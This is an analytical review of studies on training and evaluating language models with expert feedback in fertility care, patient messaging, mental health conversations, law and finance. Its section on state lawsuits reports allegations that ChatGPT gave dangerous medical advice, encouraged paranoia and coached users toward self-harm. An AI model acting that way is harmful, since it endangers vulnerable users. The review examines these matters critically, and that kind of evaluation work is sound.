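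None of these methods adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. Other methods revise the criteria during training, because a fixed rubric goes out of date as the model changes. Rezaei and colleagues (2025, cited by Mahmoud and colleagues), for example, drew new criteria from comparisons between answers.

Physicians could do the same job. ClinAlign's physicians wrote their corrections about answers from other companies' models before training started, so they could not see what shortcuts the new model would learn. Having physicians spend a few hours reading the new model's answers halfway through training, and letting them add penalties, might help more than another thousand corrected drafts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

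## Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training compared: fertility treatment and patient messages

Most medical projects try only one way of adapting a model, but two studies each apply several methods to a single clinical task, planning fertility treatment in one and drafting replies to patients' messages in the other. In both, conventional fine-tuning did about as well as DPO or better. But no expert chose the preferred answers in either study's DPO data, so the results are weak evidence of how well training on experts' preferences works.

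### Fertility treatment from hospital records

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) used 8,201 patient records from a university hospital in Sichuan, China. A model received each patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report, medical history and a few other details. It had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that makes the ovaries produce eggs.

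The 11 possible treatments are variants of three procedures. In standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF), an embryologist mixes eggs and sperm in a dish. In ICSI, the embryologist injects a single sperm into an egg. The third procedure adds genetic testing of the embryos. A poor choice can waste a cycle of treatment or dangerously overstimulate the ovaries.

It wasn't feasible for doctors to write out the reasoning behind thousands of decisions, so the researchers had a language model write it, guided by six sample cases that two senior physicians had prepared. They then fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, on the reasoning and the recorded decisions, and tried three ways of improving the fine-tuned model.

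| Method | Addition to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Guidelines in the prompt | Two blocks of text based on physicians' decision flowcharts, for use only when the model was unsure |
| DPO | Pairs of answers, with the one based on the hospital's record labelled as better and the fine-tuned model's own answer as worse |
| GRPO | A reward for matching the hospital's record |

The study calls its prompting method in-context learning, which usually means giving the model worked examples, but these prompts contained rules and no examples. DPO and GRPO used 1,678 cases, chosen to include rare treatments and the fine-tuned model's common mistakes. The GRPO reward was

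reward = 0.2 × infertility type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × drug regimen + 0.2 × dose

Each item scored 1 if it matched the record and 0 if it didn't, except that a dose got full credit if it was within 25 units of the recorded one and half credit if it was within 50. The diagnosis and the reasoning did not count toward the score.

### A narrow lead on the automatic test

| | Fine-tuning only | Guidelines in the prompt | DPO | GRPO |
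|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type matches the record | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment matches | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen matches | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| At least one recorded diagnosis found | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| All recorded diagnoses found | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
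| Average dose error, in units | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average, but by less than half a percentage point. Going by the percentages, and with about 820 test patients, it matched the recorded treatment for 22 more patients than fine-tuning alone and the recorded drug regimen for 11 fewer. Its doses were slightly further from the record. Without counting dose, the changes in treatment and regimen would raise the average reward by only about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences on the automatic test could be due to chance.

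The large percentage gains on rare treatments reflect only a few patients. In embryo testing for single-gene disorders, the F1 score rose from 56% to 77%. The percentages imply that GRPO found 10 of the 16 patients who had this treatment, compared with seven before. For standard ICSI, it found 52 of 96, down from 61.

None of the models had learned much about drug regimens. The fine-tuned model matched the record 63.7% of the time, but its F1 score averaged over the 12 regimens was only 7.8%. A model that always predicted the most common regimen and had the same accuracy would score about 6.5%. The researchers point out that several regimens can suit the same patient and that the choice varies between physicians, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

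DPO more than halved the share of patients for whom the model found a recorded diagnosis. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two long answers in each pair shared so much text that the important differences had little influence. The way the team built the pairs may also have contributed, because in 300 of the 1,678 cases DPO treated the fine-tuned model's answer as the worse one even though it had the recorded treatment and regimen. DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely.

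### Doctors preferred the model with the lower score

Specialists in reproductive medicine compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the GRPO model's on 100 cases, without knowing which was which. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and noted whether the reasoning contained irrelevant or invented information. For each case, they then chose the best of the two models' answers and a third based on what the patient's own physician had decided.

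| | Fine-tuning only | GRPO | Physician's recorded decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | Not rated |
| Clinical reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | Not rated |
| Feasibility of the treatment plan | 4.21 | 4.09 | Not rated |
| Irrelevant or invented information | 18.6% | 15.0% | Not rated |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |

The doctors chose the fine-tuned model's answer about twice as often as the GRPO model's, but the ratings were much closer, differing by 0.09 for reasoning and 0.12 for feasibility. Both differences were barely statistically significant (P = 0.048 and 0.045 after correction for multiple comparisons). A small but fairly consistent advantage can produce a large gap in votes when doctors have to pick a single winner. The study doesn't report how often the doctors agreed with one another.

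The recorded decisions came last, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the models can produce plans doctors find more useful than a physician's own. That reading is generous because the physicians' reasoning was never written down, so their decisions were shown either without reasoning or with reasoning from a language model. The physicians had also met the patient and may have known things that the reviewers didn't. The study did not look at which plans led to more pregnancies.

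### A proxy for doctors' judgement

Liu and colleagues call their result an "alignment paradox" because the doctors preferred the model with the lower automatic score. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning declined under GRPO because it rewarded only the final decisions, whereas fine-tuning had taught the model to imitate complete explanations. This is plausible, but they did not test it by rewarding the reasoning as well.

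Doctors voted on the models' answers only after training, so their opinions did not affect it. GRPO rewarded agreement with old records, and DPO always ranked the record above the model's answer. The result is therefore evidence against optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers actually want, not against expert feedback.

The comparison between the two models is weak evidence even about proxies, because GRPO hardly improved the proxy. The recorded decisions provide better evidence. They would score 100% on the automatic test by definition, yet the reviewers chose them least often, so agreement with the record was a poor measure of what the reviewers were looking for.

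To test expert feedback directly, the study would have needed to retrain the model using the reviewers' choices as preference data, then show its new answers to different doctors. It would also have needed to include the DPO model and the guideline prompts in the blind review, which left out both.

### Measuring how much a clinician would edit

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to change a machine-written reply to a patient before sending it. This measure is closer to doctors' daily work than agreement on decisions. The data included 146,000 messages, each with a clinician's reply, from 10,105 primary care patients in a large rural health system in the US.

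An LLM judge takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Anything missing counts as an addition, and any sentence left over in the draft counts as a deletion. The score is

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

where M is the number of matches, A the number of additions and D the number of deletions. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. On 50 test examples, the judge agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about whether the draft contained a match.

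Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. The clinician would delete eight sentences and add three, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score like this as a 27% reduction in editing, but that is true only in comparison with a ten-sentence draft with no matches, which would take 15 edits (ten deletions and five additions) instead of 11. Writing the reply without a draft would take only five additions.

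Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft could still save time. In this example, there are four sentences to delete for every match, so reading and deleting an unwanted sentence would have to take less than a quarter as long as writing a needed one. Precision should therefore count for more than it does in the combined score, because a long draft can cover much of what the clinician wants to say and still waste their time.

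The measure may also overstate how much clinicians would edit the drafts. It counts everything they would not have written themselves as text they would delete, but a busy nurse might well leave in a harmless extra sentence. A draft also loses points for including something useful that the clinician forgot.

### Five methods for drafting replies

The researchers analysed real messages and consulted primary care doctors and nurses to define a good reply. They identified eight themes: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, treatment planning, logistics, coordination of care, and contingency planning, such as when to call a triage nurse.

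They then tested several methods on three models with about 8 billion weights each. The simplest was a plain prompt, and the next added a description of the eight themes. Retrieval added the five most similar past messages and their real replies to the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on 144,000 past replies.

The DPO method, called TADPOLE, started from the fine-tuned models. Another language model made an "enhanced" version of each of their drafts by adding content on one theme, and a "corrupted" version by removing it. Training treated the enhanced version as better. Clinicians helped define the themes but did not choose between the versions, so their contribution was closer to a specification than to preference data.

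The researchers compared the drafts with three sets of replies. Paid clinicians wrote two of the sets, answering 100 partly synthetic messages and 300 real ones as they would with unlimited time. The third set was 300 replies that 196 clinicians had actually sent. The first three columns of this table cover the partly synthetic messages. The figures for the five methods are averages over the three small models.

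| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Edit-F1, real messages with unlimited time | Edit-F1, replies actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Themes in the prompt | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Retrieval | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DPO on themes | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
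| Gemini 2.5 Pro, themes in the prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Not tested | Not tested |

Seegmiller and colleagues emphasise a 33% relative improvement from adapting the models to the themes, but the absolute gain from DPO over the plain prompt was only 0.04 on both sets of replies written with unlimited time. Supervised fine-tuning achieved most of that gain without preference training, and it did slightly better than DPO on the replies clinicians had actually sent. Retrieval came close to fine-tuning, as it had for GPT-4 on gastrointestinal bleeding.

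The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.25 with a plain prompt, matching the best of the small models after fine-tuning and DPO. Describing the themes in the prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.23 to 0.26 but lowered Claude's to 0.22. For privacy reasons, the large models were given only the synthetic messages. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

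### Drafts that don't ask questions

The methods' replies differed much more in content than in overall score. This table shows the share of replies containing each kind of content, averaged over the three sets.

| Source of the reply | Questions about symptoms | Medical assessment | Treatment planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 36% | 34% | 19% |
| Plain prompt | 2% | 89% | 82% |
| Themes in the prompt | 26% | 94% | 79% |
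| Retrieval | 1% | 79% | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2% | 23% | 26% |
| DPO on themes | 29% | 28% | 31% |

With a plain prompt, the models gave explanations and advice when a clinician would often have asked for more information first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking acid reflux medication who was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

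Fine-tuning stopped the models from giving too much advice but did not teach them to ask questions, probably because of the replies used for training. Only 5% of the replies clinicians had actually sent asked about symptoms, compared with 23% and 79% in the two sets written with unlimited time. This is a limitation of conventional fine-tuning: a model that imitates hurried clinicians learns to be brief, but also to leave out what they left out. Clinicians' views about what a reply should contain helped to correct this here.

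However, the clinicians who had unlimited time typed their replies into a form with a separate box for each theme, which may have prompted questions they would not otherwise have asked. The same eight themes shaped the reference replies and the DPO pairs, so DPO had an advantage on those reference sets that it didn't have on the replies clinicians had actually sent.

### Why one model can't suit every clinician

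Three clinicians, a physician and two nurses, each answered the same 40 messages. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the average score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. By this measure, the best AI drafts are about as useful as a colleague's.

One patient wrote that their allergy medicine wasn't working. The first clinician replied with two sentences, expressing sympathy and asking which medicines the patient had tried. The second wrote eight sentences, asking about fever, shortness of breath, new supplements and changes of dose, then telling the patient to make an appointment and to call if the symptoms got worse. Only the question about medicines clearly appears in both replies. Either reply would score 0.2 as a draft for the other, although neither is obviously wrong.

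Some of the differences reflect considered opinions. For example, some clinicians told the researchers that a list of warning signs burdens patients more than it helps them. If half of a clinic's staff want that list and half don't, half of them will need to edit any single draft. From more of the whole clinic's data, the model can learn how common each preference is, but not which preference the clinician reading the draft has.

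Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models must adapt to individual clinicians, but they did not test this. Dartmouth attributes the 33% improvement to adapting AI to individual physicians' communication, but the models learned from many clinicians' replies pooled together. A simple test would be to retrieve only the clinician's own past replies, without changing the model's weights. Adapting to job roles might also help, since TechTarget reports that physicians in a study at NYU Langone Health preferred concise, neutral drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

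A model adapted to an individual clinician's habits will also copy that clinician's blind spots. If a doctor never asks about pregnancy, the drafts would leave that question out too. A hospital could let clinicians set the tone and length of drafts while keeping a shared list of questions that drafts must include when relevant.

### Do flawed drafts add to the workload?

Dartmouth also reports that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies. This is an inference from the edit scores. Nobody in the study edited a draft for a real patient, and the researchers have left measuring editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Gemini's precision of 0.20 implies that they would delete about 80% of a Gemini draft.

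Hospitals that use AI-drafted replies to patient messages have found small and inconsistent time savings. A 2024 randomised study, described in UC San Diego's *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication*, found that the drafts did not reduce response time, although they seemed to make replying less mentally demanding. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports low use, inconsistent time savings and edits to nearly every draft.

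The NYU study covered more than 55,000 messages in 2023 and 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians used the AI drafts about 20% of the time and replied 7% faster. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which the time spent reviewing drafts may offset. If the saving applies only to messages answered with a draft, it averages four seconds across all messages, and spending five seconds on each rejected draft would cancel it out.

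*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in which adopting a drafting tool was associated with slower replies overall, while using the drafts was associated with faster ones. Clinicians did no less work after hours. They may have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, which would have been quick to answer anyway, so the faster replies don't prove that the drafts saved time.

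### Edits as feedback

When a clinician edits a draft before sending it, the draft and the sent message form a preference pair, with the sent message as the better answer. Training on these pairs would be expert feedback in the full sense, unlike the DPO in either study, because each correction comes from a qualified specialist. Collecting the pairs would take no extra clinician time.

Edits are hard to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected names, doses and test details in AI-written visit notes, but also rearranged paragraphs and cut repetition. In the interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians complained of wordy drafts and informal language. DPO would treat a corrected dose and a shortened greeting as the same kind of evidence. An unedited draft is also ambiguous,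 because the clinician may have approved of it or been in a hurry.

Sorting the edits by type would make them more useful, and some types may not call for training. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that messages interpreting clinical information took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because there were so many. A model can't learn next week's free appointments from past corrections, so putting the clinic's calendar in the prompt would probably prevent more scheduling edits than any change to the weights. Clinicians could then focus their corrections on clinical mistakes.

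## Mental health conversations and disagreement among experts

Qualified clinicians can disagree about what a chatbot should say to someone who is thinking about suicide, even though any of them would correct a wrong dose. In 2025 OpenAI retrained ChatGPT with help from more than 170 clinicians. They rated the new answers better than the old ones, but two clinicians judging the same answer disagreed about a quarter of the time.

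### What the clinicians did for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other people. Such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The paper estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% signs of heightened attachment.

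The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 across 60 countries. Each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and advising on the general approach.

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should and shouldn't respond. Mental health experts from outside the company reviewed the definitions. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, says that no aircraft can do this, offers a grounding exercise, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

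The taxonomies guided the training and the tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians' ideal replies were used as examples for conventional fine-tuning, or whether their ratings were used as a reward. OpenAI also changed the product, for example by adding reminders to take breaks and sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

### Clinicians' ratings and automatic tests

OpenAI released the updated model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and measured the improvement in three ways.

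| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Number of answers in that comparison | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Automatic test: answers meeting OpenAI's standard, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automatic test: answers meeting OpenAI's standard, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
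| Real conversations: estimated fall in undesired answers since August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The clinicians' ratings are the only human judgements in the table, and they are hard to interpret. A 39% fall in bad answers could be from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. The ratings also compare the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5, so some of the gain may have come from the earlier switch to GPT-5 rather than from this update. OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had written each answer.

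On the automatic tests, undesired answers fell by 89%, 61% and 94%. These falls are larger than those in the clinicians' ratings, which may be due to the different baseline but probably also reflects how the tests were designed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the answers against the company's policies, and the developers built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. Such tests give an advantage to a new model that fails on different cases.

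Automatic graders can also be too lenient. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a separate test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. An early version of its LLM judge gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians.

Clinicians in OpenAI's project agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they called between a fifth and half of the answers undesirable, their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) would be between 0.09 and 0.54. A score of 92% on the automatic test therefore means that 92% of answers met OpenAI's written standard, though many clinicians might still object to some of them.

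### Updates since October 2025

Later models have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new default model scored 88.3% on automatic tests for psychosis and mania, down from 94.4% for the October model, and 94.5% for emotional reliance, down from 98.6%. The version that reasons before answering scored 68.4% on psychosis and mania. Early measurements of the default model in real conversations suggested a slight improvement on psychosis and mania and a decline on emotional reliance, but neither change was statistically reliable.

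GPT-5.2 scored higher on all three subjects in December 2025, according to dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that scores on a set of hard self-harm cases rose from 92.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 98.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, fell to 91.7% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use by having it rewrite the last reply in past conversations. OpenAI predicted that the share of replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The predicted drop could be due to chance, since OpenAI checked several categories of content using a lenient significance test.

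The clinicians also helped with conversations in which danger emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in a later conversation. Clinicians advised on when to create a summary and how long to use it. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved further on these conversations, and on tests of self-harm and emotional reliance for users under 18.

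### Three psychiatrists rate 360 answers

OpenAI gives only an overall rate of agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how experts disagree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of varying severity, some describing them openly and others only hinting at them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The GPT-5 version was from August 2025, before OpenAI's update.

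Three US-trained psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 answers on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

The table's last column gives the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in single ratings that reflects real differences between answers. The rest comes from the raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

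| Quality | Rater A, average | Rater B, average | Rater C, average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.16 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
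| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.27 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.30 |

The overall ICC was 0.27. It may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality. Most harm ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little real difference for raters to agree on.

Agreement was poor on every subject, but Jafari and colleagues emphasise that it was worst on suicide and self-harm, the subjects of seven of the ten most disputed answers. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and answers about hallucinations were just as disputed as those about suicide.

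### Why the psychiatrists differed

In interviews after the ratings, Rater A said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed answers that contained nothing harmful. Rater B cared most about whether an answer would lead the user to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat. Rater C stressed that a chatbot knows nothing about a user's culture or circumstances.

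The effect is clearest in their views on boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible but defensible clinical philosophies, which better measurement could not reconcile. The interviews support this, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries meant that the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when needed. An answer that recommended a psychiatrist but had no disclaimer fits neither description.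 With separate yes-or-no criteria for the disclaimer and the referral, the psychiatrists might have agreed about what each answer contained and disagreed only about how much a missing disclaimer mattered.

The researchers interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this psychiatrist found the answers especially dangerous. But in the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C apparently found them the least harmful and objected mainly to their boundaries and lack of empathy.

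### Averaging the ratings

Averaging works well when experts share a standard and make independent mistakes. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.52, but the ICC for boundaries rose only from 0.09 to 0.22. The standard formula implies that it would take about 32 similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75 for boundaries. Even then, the average would only be a more precise measure of that panel's mix of views.

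When raters use different standards, their average score can describe a judgment that none of them made. If Rater A gives an answer's boundaries a 4 and Rater C gives them a 2, the mean is 3. Neither psychiatrist thought the answer fit the rubric's description of a 3, which is an answer that has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive.

Averaging experts' ratings can also lead training towards an answer no expert would choose. Suppose a user mentions thoughts of suicide but no plan, and two experts rate three possible replies. Each expert considers a reply acceptable if they rate it at least 4.

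| Reply | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the thoughts and continues the conversation | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Says that it is an AI and immediately gives a crisis line | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Asks one brief question, then gives a crisis line | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A reward model trained on the averages would give the highest score to the third reply, the only one that neither expert finds acceptable. A majority vote would avoid this if a third expert sided with one of the first two, but the outcome would then depend on which experts the developer happened to recruit.

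Asking experts to choose between answers instead of scoring them removes the disagreement that arises when some experts score more harshly than others. If one psychiatrist gives every answer a point less than a colleague does, the two will still make the same choices. But this method would not remove the disagreement between Experts 1 and 2, who rank the replies differently.

### Settling differences by discussion

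Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because it might only produce conformity and there may be no right answer to find.

Evidence from the VERA-MH project is more encouraging. In the first round, 15 clinicians with little training in the rubric gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The team then reduced the number of response options. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a later round in which six clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. So clinicians can agree well on at least some questions about suicide when the rubric is clear.

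The conversations may also have been easier to tell apart than the answers Jafari's psychiatrists rated, since clinicians judged 30.7% of the chatbots' behaviour to be best practice and 23.9% to have high potential for harm. Even so, in 27.5% of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

More calibration doesn't always produce high agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, three clinicians held two calibration sessions, but their agreement was only 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. They differed mainly over whether a criterion applied to a conversation. Discussion seems worth trying first because it can reveal unclear wording, but developers should keep the original ratings so that a negotiated answer doesn't hide a real disagreement.

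### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

Another option is to record how the experts disagree. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) does this in MENTAT, a set of 203 psychiatry questions that US clinicians wrote without help from a language model. Most have one correct answer, but the clinicians deliberately made 57 ambiguous. These cover documentation and triage, such as whether to admit someone against their will.

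Eight experts rated each of the five possible answers to these questions from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons between pairs of answers and fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model:

P(expert prefers answer i to answer j) = σ(c + d × (s(i) − s(j)))

Here s is an answer's hidden score, as in the ordinary model, and c and d are adjustments for each expert. d is larger for experts who separate good and bad answers more sharply. The hidden scores determine each answer's probability of being preferred. If only two answers were plausible and one scored 0.4 higher, their probabilities would be about 60% and 40%.

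These probabilities can serve as soft labels, which divide credit between answers instead of treating one as correct. The table shows the training loss for two models with each label.

| Model's probabilities for the two answers | Loss if the first answer is the only correct one | Loss with a 60–40 soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The conventional label rewards the confident model, while the soft label rewards the one that reflects the experts' uncertainty. Soft labels are useful if the model reports its uncertainty to a doctor. They are less useful for a chatbot that has to send one reply, because a model that has learned how the experts' opinions are divided might choose at random between two ways of responding to a suicidal user.

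The final labels also don't record which experts preferred which answer, so readers can't tell from them whether the division reflects different approaches to treatment. The researchers didn't treat every opinion as valid, either. One expert identified answers that were objectively wrong, and the team set the probability of those answers to zero. Lamparth and colleagues designed MENTAT for testing, and its 57 ambiguous questions are too few to train a general chatbot.

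In their tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged above 90% on diagnosis and treatment but only 48% on triage and 46% on documentation. Those models are now old, and the low scores are hard to interpret because the tests accepted only one answer to questions designed to divide experts.

### Training for a stated approach

A developer could instead choose one approach and disclose it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they rate anything, then giving more weight to those whose framework suits the product. A crisis hotline, for example, might want experts who put immediate safety first.

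This would make the choice visible, but declared frameworks may not predict ratings well. Raters A and B both gave their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together, but their average ratings differed by 0.43 points. The study had only three psychiatrists, too few to separate the effects of schools of practice from those of personal habits.

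Choosing an approach is also harder for ChatGPT than for a hotline, because the next user might be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues propose that models respond more cautiously, or pass the conversation to a person, on subjects where experts disagree most. But experts also disagree about what caution requires. One psychiatrist thinks it is safe to end a conversation quickly with a hotline number, while another thinks doing so abandons the user.

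OpenAI's taxonomies state its approach by defining which answers count as desirable. The company also reports how often its clinicians agreed, which many developers don't do. But it has not explained what the clinicians disagreed about or how it resolved those disagreements, so outsiders can't tell which clinicians' views the model learned.

### Outside evidence and the states' lawsuits

The outside studies described here provide little evidence on whether the October update worked. Jafari and colleagues tested the version before it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that 23.9% of ratings were in the high-harm category, but that figure combines several chatbots. It does suggest that serious failures were still common in simulated conversations about suicide.

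On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

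OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In an earlier case over a teenager's death, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, as dig.watch reports.

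The states' claims are allegations, and Levy's report doesn't date the conversations behind them, so they can't show whether the model improved after October 2025. The claims and OpenAI's reported gains could also both be true. By the company's estimate, 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 2% of them received a harmful answer, that would be 3,000 people a week, and a 65% reduction would still leave 1,050.

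## Law, finance and drug development

Outside medicine, specialists have helped test language models more often than train them. The evidence that their feedback improves models in these fields is limited. In law, most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and in drug development, most comes from one small trial.

### Professionals write the questions and the criteria

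*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), released by Scale AI in November 2025, is a test of 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, written by 182 professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on their own work and on questions from clients, and the tasks cover 114 countries.

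The experts also wrote 10 to 30 criteria per task, 19,356 in all, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge applies them as in HealthBench. One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without forced sales. An answer gets 10 points for listing all four steps the expert had in mind, from changing the timing of payments to selling assets. An answer that lists only three gets no points for that criterion, although under PRBench's rules each criterion should cover only one thing.

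A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert then marked each criterion as justified or not and accepted 93.9% of them, leaving about one disputed criterion per task. The reviewers judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, which doesn't show whether the list left out something important.

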